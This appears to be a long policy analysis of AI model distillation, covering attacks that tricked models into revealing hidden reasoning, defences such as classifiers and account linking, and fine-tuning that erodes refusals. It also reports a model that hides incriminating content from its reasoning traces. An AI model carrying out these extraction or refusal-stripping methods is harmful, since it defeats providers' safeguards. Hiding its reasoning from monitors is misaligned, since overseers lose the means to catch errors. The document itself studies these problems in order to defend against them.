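The limits on what users can see also sometimes failed. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning traces but give the user's software an encrypted version to send back later in the conversation. OpenAI says the operators manipulated the model into restating the protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into its databases. Anthropic attributes the same trick to Moonshot and DeepSeek. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that allowed this, and told Johnson that other companies' models had the same weakness.

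A developer can find such a weakness with few resources. One developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, trying a different way to extract the reasoning in each. The great majority failed, but the developer then ran a larger campaign with the ones that had worked.

### Did restricted and better-protected models escape?

Two of Anthropic's September findings bear on whether tiered access works. The company had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public, and it had seen Zhipu give up on Fable and switch to models with weaker safeguards.

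The finding about Mythos is encouraging, but a restricted model has few users, so we would expect few copiers among them even if the vetting were useless. If copiers controlled one in every 1,000 accounts on the ordinary service, and Anthropic gave 200 randomly chosen customers access to a restricted model, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them were copiers. Anthropic can also report only the attempts it noticed, and it might not notice a copier who used an approved customer's stolen key to make six requests a day.

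Restricting Mythos probably kept copiers away because resellers could not open thousands of accounts for it. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, since MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model in less than a day, and copiers evidently want the best model they can reach. But the Mythos case is weak evidence about a restricted tier with tens of thousands of customers, where resellers would have far more accounts to steal or rent.

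Zhipu's switch is more informative because it shows a copier responding to a safeguard. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu built security exercises from public collections of software flaws and wanted strong models to solve them. It tried Fable first. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks spoiled the results, and Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned their reasons, and it benefits if people believe its safeguards work.

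Even if the story is entirely accurate, Zhipu still got its data by collecting solutions from the other developer's model, and it used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. How much Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu therefore depends on how much better a teacher Fable would have been than the model Zhipu used instead. If several companies sell models of similar strength, what a copier can get depends largely on the least protected one.

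The safeguards that deterred Zhipu were also designed to stop people from attacking computers. They hindered Zhipu because it wanted security skills. A copier collecting ordinary programming answers would rarely trigger them. Ordinary-looking data can still improve a student model's ability to attack, as OpenAI's experiment with defensive tasks showed.

### How sure is the attribution?

In February Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same behaviour. It said the metadata from some requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and the metadata from others matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity matched the timing of its published product plans.

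Some of the September cases probably rest on stronger evidence, because the accused companies also used Claude for the engineering work, and their requests showed Anthropic what they were doing. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

Working out how many exchanges belong to each company is harder than identifying the companies. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to divide the traffic among the three companies. It hasn't published an error range for any of its figures. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common method of collecting reasoning traces also has harmless uses, so copying is hard to tell from legitimate work.

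OpenAI disclosed less. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson found no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to provide any, citing security.

The advisory offers little support for its attributions, and part of it is hard to make sense of. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models they say DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain how DeepSeek copied two models before their public release. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so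 Moonshot did not need to evade access limits to use it.

Several sources agree that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu copied American models, which makes the claim more likely to be true. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agencies relied on what the American developers told them.

### What the accused replied

Moonshot denied that K3 was a copy. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, credits the model's performance to original architecture. Moonshot says its design changes made training scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as it did for the previous model, K2. This could be true even if K3 also learned from Claude, because better architecture and better training data help in different ways. The article also reports a more telling concession from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot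 for giving away so strong a model but accepted that distillation alone could not explain its performance.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports an argument about timing from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. By Xian's dates, Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had only 15 days to train a frontier model on Fable's answers. This rules out building K3 from scratch on those answers. They could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can add new examples in the last stages of training within days.

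Anthropic did not back up the government's claim that Moonshot built K3 on Fable. Its September account of Moonshot's campaign describes traffic overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable line of models. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic chose not to publish, but the public evidence that Moonshot copied Claude is much stronger than the public evidence that it built K3 on Fable.

Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that China's foreign ministry called the advisory's accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's questions. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses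 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

American developers do train on Chinese models' outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, which used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, and Thinking Machines used it legally. The ministry has a point about the technique, and several of the experts Shen cites also objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Neither ministry's reported reply addressed the use of stolen payment cards and false identities, which would be fraud regardless of what the buyer did with the answers.

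### How much did the copying help?

American accounts differ widely on how much the Chinese developers depend on distillation. In February Anthropic wrote that the developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

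The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefited. Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimated how much training data the February figures represent, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By that estimate, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges looked like a small team's experiment with a negligible effect on its next model.

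By September that reassurance about DeepSeek was out of date. At the same assumed length of about 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would total 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion.

These totals probably overstate the amount of useful training data. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most of them were used to clean data that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot used the requests it forwarded to serve paying customers as well as for training. Many exchanges must also have been failures or near-duplicates.

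A copier needs far fewer than 151 million exchanges, though. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts the usual dataset for supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model trains on finished answers, at around a million prompts with good responses. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's traffic, about 1.5 million exchanges would still have got through. So the size of a campaign doesn't prove that the copier gained a lot from it, and cutting that size sharply may not reduce the gain much.

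Lambert doubts that copying is decisive, mainly because supervised fine-tuning on copied answers comes early in a long training process. It can be very useful when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics, but the developer still has to filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning afterward. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, copied answers account for a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best source of answers to train on, and that Fable came out too late to have had much effect on K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

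Lambert also dismisses the idea that Chinese developers rely on top American models as graders during reinforcement learning, which he considers too expensive and too messy. He wrote that the samples Anthropic had reported were very few. That was fair for DeepSeek in February, but Anthropic's later report describes Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude to judge answers, and Zhipu using it to score training data and write tasks with their solutions. Grading a dataset once is much cheaper than grading every attempt in a long training run, so Lambert may be right about reinforcement learning and still underrate how much a good judge helps a copier.

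Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build training environments and internal software and to work on model architecture, much as engineers at other companies use it. This help wasn't distillation, and it would leave no trace in the student model's training data. Nobody has estimated how much it was worth, but it could easily have mattered more than the copied answers.

Some supporters of a tougher line make only limited claims about how much copying explains China's progress. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling copying "part of the reason". Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies involved, concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed" and that Chinese developers make advances of their own. They worry that copying makes those developers look more independent than they are. The Washington think tank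 CNAS (2026) argues that even a modest gain could matter, because Chinese developers keep what they learn from each generation of American models and will increasingly use their own models to speed up their research.

Copying on this scale very likely saved the Chinese developers time, especially in agentic coding, which most of the campaigns targeted, and in fields that were new to them. No published evidence shows that it was the core of their work. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, argues in Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* that if American developers restricted their best models and permanently ended this copying, the setback would be temporary. He expects independent developers to suffer most, since companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have plenty of data from their own products.

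## How well do defences against copying work, and what do they cost honest users?

Judging by figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, defences against copying have made a model's hidden reasoning much harder to extract. They do far less to protect final answers, which a provider has to give to paying customers. The defences also harm honest customers, mostly by breaking their software and preventing them from reading the model's reasoning.

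| Defence | What it acts on | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising or encrypting reasoning | The text a user can read | Final answers and the summaries themselves |
| Tying reasoning to its conversation | Encrypted reasoning that the user's software sends back | Attempts to extract reasoning within a single request |
| Safeguard classifiers | Single requests and answers | Requests that look ordinary |
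| Linking accounts | Groups of accounts with one customer behind them | Accounts with nothing visible in common |
| Identity checks | The opening of accounts | Stolen keys and bought transcripts |
| Usage limits | Volume per account | Light use of many accounts |
| Charging for blocked requests | The price of trial and error | Copiers with money or stolen cards |
| Altering answers | Their value as training data | Copiers who test what they collect |

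### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Providers send customers the model's encrypted reasoning so that the customer's software can return it with the next message. The software sends the whole conversation back each time, and the model works better if it can see its earlier reasoning. Anthropic tells developers that Claude's reasoning arrives as encrypted "thinking blocks" for this purpose. The customer can store a block but can't read it, since Anthropic keeps the key.

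The weak point of encrypting a model's reasoning is that the model can still read it, though the customer can't. The July campaign against OpenAI exploited this by moving encrypted reasoning into a different conversation.

Both companies now tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can use a block of reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged, including the developer's general instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. In principle, the server can check this with only a short fingerprint of the preceding text, stored inside the encrypted block and compared with the conversation when the block comes back.

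Copiers could also have moved a new model's reasoning to an older model that was easier to trick, so both companies restrict this. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning from other models, but one that moves from Fable 5.2 to an older model loses Fable's reasoning. 许 reports that with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning, so a reseller can't pass it between unrelated accounts.

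None of this stops someone from asking for the reasoning in the same request that produces it. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests, using past successful attacks as examples, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. It also uses one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes. According to 日本時事新聞, the second classifier also checks the values that the model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

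Requests meant to copy a model are hard to distinguish from ordinary questions. In February, Anthropic described prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A model can do that by composing a new explanation, without revealing any hidden text, and the explanation is still useful for training. A pupil who asks how the model solved an equation is making much the same request, so blocking all such requests would make the model a very poor maths tutor.

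### False alarms when attempts are rare

Anthropic reports that its classifiers for extraction attempts wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even that rate may matter if real attempts are rare, because many of the flagged requests could then be legitimate.

Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are extraction attempts, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests.

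| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest requests | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of copying attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests. If 100 of a million requests are attempts, it blocks 95 of them and about 1,000 honest requests, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct. Catching the other five attempts would barely change that share. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The same classifier does much better during a large campaign. If 10,000 of the million requests were attempts, it would block 9,500 of them and about 990 honest requests, so about 91% of its blocks would be correct.

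A provider can probably accept this when the penalty is one failed request, but it can't reasonably close an account on the same evidence. To close an account, it needs to combine evidence from many requests, and preferably many accounts.

Suppose 1,000 accounts share payment details and are active at the same times. Each sends four requests in two days, the average in the campaign OpenAI counted, and one of the four is an extraction attempt. The classifier would flag about 953 of the group's 4,000 requests, compared with about four in an honest group of the same size. A single flag on one account is weak evidence, but 953 flags across the group make it almost certain that the group is attempting extraction.

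Pooling works even when the signal is nearly useless on single requests. Suppose a classifier looks for prompts that might be used to collect training data, and it catches only 5% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest prompts. If each of the 1,000 accounts sends one such prompt and three innocent ones, the group will get about 80 flags. An honest group sending as many prompts would get about 40, and would rarely get more than 60 by chance. This matters for distillation from final answers, because each prompt can be one that any office might send.

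The calculation assumes that mistakes about honest users are independent, but often they aren't. Three hundred students doing the same exercise over a university network send similar prompts at similar times, so if the classifier wrongly flags one of them, it will probably wrongly flag most. Resellers also make copying harder to detect by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests. A provider should look for several kinds of link between accounts before closing them all.

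### Linking accounts and limiting their use

In its February investigation of DeepSeek, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. An honest start-up might also max out a new account or generate that much traffic on launch day.

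OpenAI closes linked accounts together. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, after a large increase over the summer. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Resellers replace accounts easily, so a ban after a month does little more than remove the account, but a ban after two hours also prevents most of the data collection.

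The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare what they see. If someone copying a model spreads 4,000 requests evenly over four companies, each company sees only 1,000 of them.

Identity checks are meant to stop copiers from opening fake accounts. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI now requires anyone who resells direct access to its models to pass a review first, but a company that builds an OpenAI model into a feature of its own app doesn't need approval. These checks may make fake accounts much more expensive, but they can't stop a copier who uses a key stolen from a real customer.

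Usage limits work best when they are selective, since a low quota for everyone would most hurt honest people who use the model heavily. Anthropic applies stricter limits to accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, but only if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated probing expensive, but the amounts seem too small to deter a company. The unnamed developer in Anthropic's September report sent more than 12,000 requests while looking for a method that worked. If Anthropic had blocked them all and charged the list price for input to Claude Opus 5.5, the bill would have been about $24 for prompts of 500 tokens each, or $2,400 for conversations of 50,000 tokens each. Limits and bans probably deter copiers much more.

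### What the companies measured

Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that early evidence suggested copiers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. This figure counts only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens than before.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the figure is Anthropic's own estimate of what copiers extracted on its platform. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the estimate would fall if a copier switched to an unnoticed method or moved to a cloud platform outside the count, just as it would if the copier gave up. The company concedes that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get past the full set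 of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

Even after a 99% cut, a copier can still have more than the 1,000 reasoning traces that Muennighoff and colleagues used. However, a developer who wanted broad gains in programming would need many more.

OpenAI ran a laboratory test to measure the average success rate of attacks. Six AI models carried out the attacks, using only the information an outside user would have and adjusting their approach to the target's responses.

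| Reasoning the attacker wants | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier turns of a conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The newer model and defences arrived together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The success rate probably fell further for earlier turns than for the current request because tying reasoning to its conversation helps only with earlier turns. For the current request, the provider has to rely on the model's training and the classifiers.

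Because the test uses deliberate attacks, it avoids the problem of unnoticed attacks in real traffic, but it covers only the methods that six attacking models came up with. A low average success rate can also leave a risk, because an attacker needs only one reliable method for a campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 independent attempts succeeded, the attacker would have 24 successes to study. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them after every update.

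None of these figures covers training on final answers or summaries of the reasoning, which a copier who still has access can keep collecting.

### Making answers worse to learn from

As a more aggressive measure, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copier gets less from each answer.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes one way to do something like this. The teacher normally picks each token in proportion to its probability $p(v)$. The method shifts those probabilities toward tokens that would make a student worse. In simplified form,

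$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\lambda h(v)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\lambda h(u)}}$$

Here $h(v)$ estimates how much a student would lose by training on token $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the provider gives that loss. In the soup example, suppose "thick" were harmful to a student, with $\lambda h = 1.5$, and the other words were neutral. The probability of "thick" would rise from 5% to about 19%, and that of "hot" would fall from 55% to 47%, but most of the text would still look normal.

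*Antidistillation Sampling* tests its method on two sets of mathematics problems, comparing it with ordinary random sampling at the same level of teacher accuracy. In a talk on the paper, the presenter said that when the teacher was right about 80% of the time, the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The traces were mostly reasonable but contained odd fragments, such as computer protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The presenter conceded that people could probably get around the method with filters.

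A serious copier would look for such fragments. The agencies' own advisory says Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A copier could discard strange passages, have another model grade the answers, or keep only solutions that pass a test.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats copying as a contest between a teacher model that must stay useful and a student model that adapts. The difficulty they describe is that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. Their student gives extra weight to the most valuable examples. This assumption is sensible because a defence tested only on students that learn equally from everything would look better than it is. Allouah and colleagues also derive a defence that suppresses the outputs most useful for distillation, but it faces the same conflict,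 because a clear worked solution helps both a person learning the material and a model being trained to copy.

Altering answers also makes false alarms more harmful than blocking does. In the base-rate example, 1,000 honest customers would get a worse answer without knowing it, and an engineer among them might build something that relies on it. Customers who were blocked would at least know to try again. A provider that does alter answers should probably do so only for groups of accounts with strong evidence against them, and should leave out detail rather than add mistakes.

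A *watermark* can help a provider detect copying. It is a statistical pattern in the text that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can detect. For instance, before each token, the provider might use the key and the last few words to split the vocabulary in half, then slightly favour one half. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up some of the preference. If an unrelated model writes 100,000 tokens, about 50,000 should come from the favoured halves, with a typical variation of about 160. If a suspected copy produces 51,000, the excess is more than six times that variation and very unlikely to be chance.

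Watermarking a model's answers wouldn't prevent copying, and a copier could weaken the mark by rewording the answers or mixing them with other data. But the mark could supply the evidence missing from most public accusations of copying, especially against an open-weight model, which the provider could test on its own machines.

### The bill for honest customers

Tying a model's reasoning to its conversation causes trouble for people with legitimate reasons to edit that conversation. A long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary or cut a long tool result to save space, and a developer may change the settings halfway through. On OpenAI's newer models, any of these changes makes the system drop the reasoning after it. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. Anthropic's API returns an error unless the developer has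 chosen to drop the affected reasoning.

The companies say developers can adapt. Both tell them to add to the end of a conversation without changing what came before, and OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations, which keeps later reasoning usable. Anthropic also phased the change in. With Fable 5.1, the error applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. This spared established customers but still affected resellers, who always need new accounts. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account, so established customers must now update their software before switching.

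Wrong blocks are a smaller burden for most people. If errors were spread evenly, a programmer whose agent sends 500 requests a day would have at most one wrongly blocked every two days. If the user is charged for a blocked conversation of 50,000 tokens, it would cost 20 cents at the Opus 5.5 input price, but a block that stops an overnight job could cost much more. Errors aren't spread evenly, so someone who teaches reasoning or studies how models explain themselves may run into far more of them. OpenAI's November account doesn't include a false-positive rate, so its low attack success rates are hard to judge, because a system that refused every request would score 0%.

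Providers also lose money. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 5.5 list prices, each trillion would be worth $4 million if all input and $20 million if all output, though discounts and cheaper models would reduce this.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. To link accounts, a provider must compare payments, network addresses, timing and the content of prompts across people who may be unconnected. Anthropic also shares what it calls technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. A network address reveals much less than a conversation would, but if one company wrongly links an honest customer to a copier, several could come to suspect that customer.

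Users' most pointed complaints are about no longer being able to see the model's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes opening the logs that Anthropic's programming tool had saved on his computer. Where he expected the model's reasoning, he found only a 600-character encrypted signature. He warns people not to promise anyone an audit trail based on such logs. Anthropic charges for the reasoning whether or not it displays it.

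O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that hiding a model's reasoning makes it less safe, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong and without it a bad process can run longer. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files mistakes an old client folder for a duplicate. Someone reading the full trace could stop the agent before it deletes the folder, but a summary might leave out the mistake.

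Customers have some alternatives. According to McCanna, Anthropic will provide full reasoning under an enterprise agreement, which helps large firms but not someone working alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company looks for signs of misaligned behaviour in all tool-using work that GPT-6 Astra does for outside users, and that this monitoring takes significant computing power. But OpenAI can't know that a particular client folder matters, and customers have to trust monitoring they can't inspect.

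According to the same document, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning contains and less likely to include incriminating information, so even those who can read the traces have reason not to rely on them too heavily. The customer can still log what the agent does and require permission before it deletes anything. This would protect the client folder more dependably than reading the trace, but it wouldn't explain why the agent wanted to delete the folder.

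### Copying can move to another provider

Anthropic warns that copiers can switch to a less protected model, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. That model may even be one of Anthropic's own, since the company's new extraction classifiers run on its main recent models and Zhipu switched partly to an older one.

Copiers are also paying customers, which gives providers a reason not to stop them. Suppose a copier has $10 million to spend and two companies sell equally good models. If the first company turns the copier away, it loses $10 million and annoys some honest users with false alarms, while the copier simply buys the answers from the second. The first company's defences hurt the copier only to the extent that its model is better to copy from. If there were ten such companies and nine had strong defences, the tenth could expect all the copiers' business, so its incentive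 to keep its defences weak would grow as the others strengthened theirs.

Developers have good reason to share their defences instead of treating them as trade secrets. Anthropic says it published its methods partly to persuade other developers and platforms that effective protection is possible. OpenAI advises companies to agree with their partners on when to take action against an account, so that a copier banned by one can't move to another with looser rules.

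Even if all closed providers cooperated, copiers could still use open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read in full. Shared defences can therefore protect at most the lead that closed models have over the best open ones.

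## What risks does a fine-tuning API add?

A fine-tuning API lets customers change how a hosted model behaves, which can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, whether or not the customer intends this. But the provider keeps the weights, so it can check the customer's training data, test the fine-tuned model, monitor how it is used and switch it off.

### What happens when a customer fine-tunes a model

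OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer fine-tunes a model. The customer prepares a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer then uploads the file and chooses a model to train. OpenAI runs the training and tests the new model for safety. If the model passes, the customer can send it requests like any other model.

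The training uses the same kind of text loss as distillation, with the customer's answers in place of a teacher's. For each batch of examples, the software calculates the loss $L$, works out how a small change to each weight would affect it, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\eta$ is the step size. If a hospital fine-tuned the model on 3,000 notes in batches of 30, and went through the full set three times, it would update the weights 300 times.

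LoRA, a common shortcut for fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of weights $W$, the tuned model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller grids. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold only 131,072, so a provider can cheaply store a separate correction for each customer.

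Fine-tuning gives a customer more influence over a model than prompting does because it can change the weights that produce refusals. A prompt leaves those weights unchanged, and they still help compute every word of the answer. The effect of fine-tuning lasts, and it can extend to requests unlike any in the training file. The customer also no longer needs an unusual prompt that a classifier might notice.

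### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Stanford University's AI institute HAI (2024) reported that fine-tuning on even harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safety to some extent. One likely reason is that the loss, as in distillation, measures performance only on the examples supplied. If none of them is a dangerous request, a model that has lost its refusals can score just as well as one that has kept them.

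A toy model shows how the loss of refusals could come about. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}$$

where $d$ is how dangerous the request looks and $b$ is the model's general inclination to refuse. With $b = -1$, the model refuses a dangerous request ($d = 4$) 95% of the time and an innocent one ($d = -3$) 2% of the time. Every example in the customer's file shows the model answering, so training pushes $b$ down. If $b$ falls by 2, the model refuses the dangerous request only 73% of the time. If it falls by 4, the figure is 27%.

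In this toy model, the push from each example is proportional to the model's current chance of refusing it. An example with a 50% chance of refusal pushes 25 times as hard as one with a 2% chance. Harmless data may therefore do the most damage where the original model was too cautious. For instance, a poison control centre might fine-tune a model because it keeps refusing legitimate questions about overdoses.

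A model's refusals can rely on some of the same parts of the network as its ordinary tasks. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a defence that looks for "safety neurons", units that respond consistently to harmful requests. The defence has to leave out any that also matter for general tasks. Training on a customer's task can change these shared units and so disrupt the model's refusals.

Fine-tuning's effect on a model's safety varies a great deal. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on open models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In one test, training on harmless data cut refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 6% in a Llama model and from 100% to 22% in a Qwen model. In another, training on 5,000 general-purpose examples raised the Llama model's refusals from 82% to 95% and left the Qwen model's almost unchanged. The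 first test reproduced a known attack, while the second was closer to what an ordinary customer does. Most honest customers may therefore do little harm, but a provider can't assume that a model tuned on harmless data is safe.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini confirm in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) that researchers have used a fine-tuning API to undo commercial models' refusals, with training data that passed the provider's checks.

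### What providers offer now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Since 2 July 2026, only organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to train new ones, according to OpenAI. Tessl reports that the company won't add newer models to the service. OpenAI will stop allowing training after the first week of January 2027, and will shut down the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, along with customers' tuned versions of them, on 14 January. A model tuned in the last week of training will therefore be available for little more than a week.

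OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an even earlier end date, 23 October 2026, for tuned versions of o4-mini, a reasoning model. A customer guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, that OpenAI was saving money. OpenAI's published timeline does not mention safety, so the closure is poor evidence that the company found fine-tuning too dangerous.

OpenAI's models also remain open to fine-tuning on Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI. Microsoft will allow training of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and will run the tuned models until 14 October 2027. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that Microsoft extended training of those two models for current customers in February 2026. In May, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the customer supplies a way to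 grade the model's answers rather than example answers, as generally available but "gated". Customers can therefore tune a stronger OpenAI model through Microsoft than through OpenAI's own service.

In *Together Post-Training*, the cloud company Together AI invites customers to write their own training procedure for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and to own the result.

| Service | Models | Who can train them | Who controls the tuned model |
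|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 generation | Recently active customers, until January 2027 | OpenAI |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 generation | Customers, until at least April 2027 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Existing customers | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement | Customers admitted through a gate | Microsoft |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Business customers | Google |
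| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Business customers | Amazon |
| Together AI | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and other open-weight models | Customers | The customer |

### Where the provider can intervene

*Antibody* (2026) describes the usual hosted arrangement, in which the provider fully controls the training and only the dataset comes from outside. This gives the provider several chances to catch a problem.

The first is deciding who may fine-tune. OpenAI's July rule selects customers by how recently they used the service, which has little to do with whether they are trustworthy. Proper vetting would keep out more people with bad intentions, but someone could still steal an approved customer's account. Vetting also doesn't stop an honest customer from accidentally weakening the model's refusals, or that customer's own users from exploiting that.

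The provider also chooses which models customers can fine-tune. Removing refusals mostly exposes abilities that a model already has, so withholding the strongest models limits the possible damage. But an older model can still have enough knowledge to be dangerous, and customers who need the newest model cannot fine-tune it.

Screening the training data catches blatant cases. Microsoft stops a job if the training file contains harmful content above a set severity and tells the customer which categories caused the failure. A filter like this can miss data whose examples look harmless one at a time, as well as ordinary data that happens to weaken the model's refusals. It can also reject good data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean file as unsafe without a clear explanation.

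After training, the provider can test the model itself. OpenAI checks 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. None of the 13 is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons, though "illicit" presumably covers some of both. A fixed test can also miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances the test doesn't recreate. OpenAI tells customers which categories failed, which helps honest customers fix their data but would also help someone trying to get a harmful model past the test.

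Test results can be unstable too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied 150 saved versions of tuned models to test whether trivial differences in training, such as the random seed, changed their safety scores. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset had passed but later failed with the same settings. OpenAI responded with an update, so the cause was probably a change in its system rather than chance.

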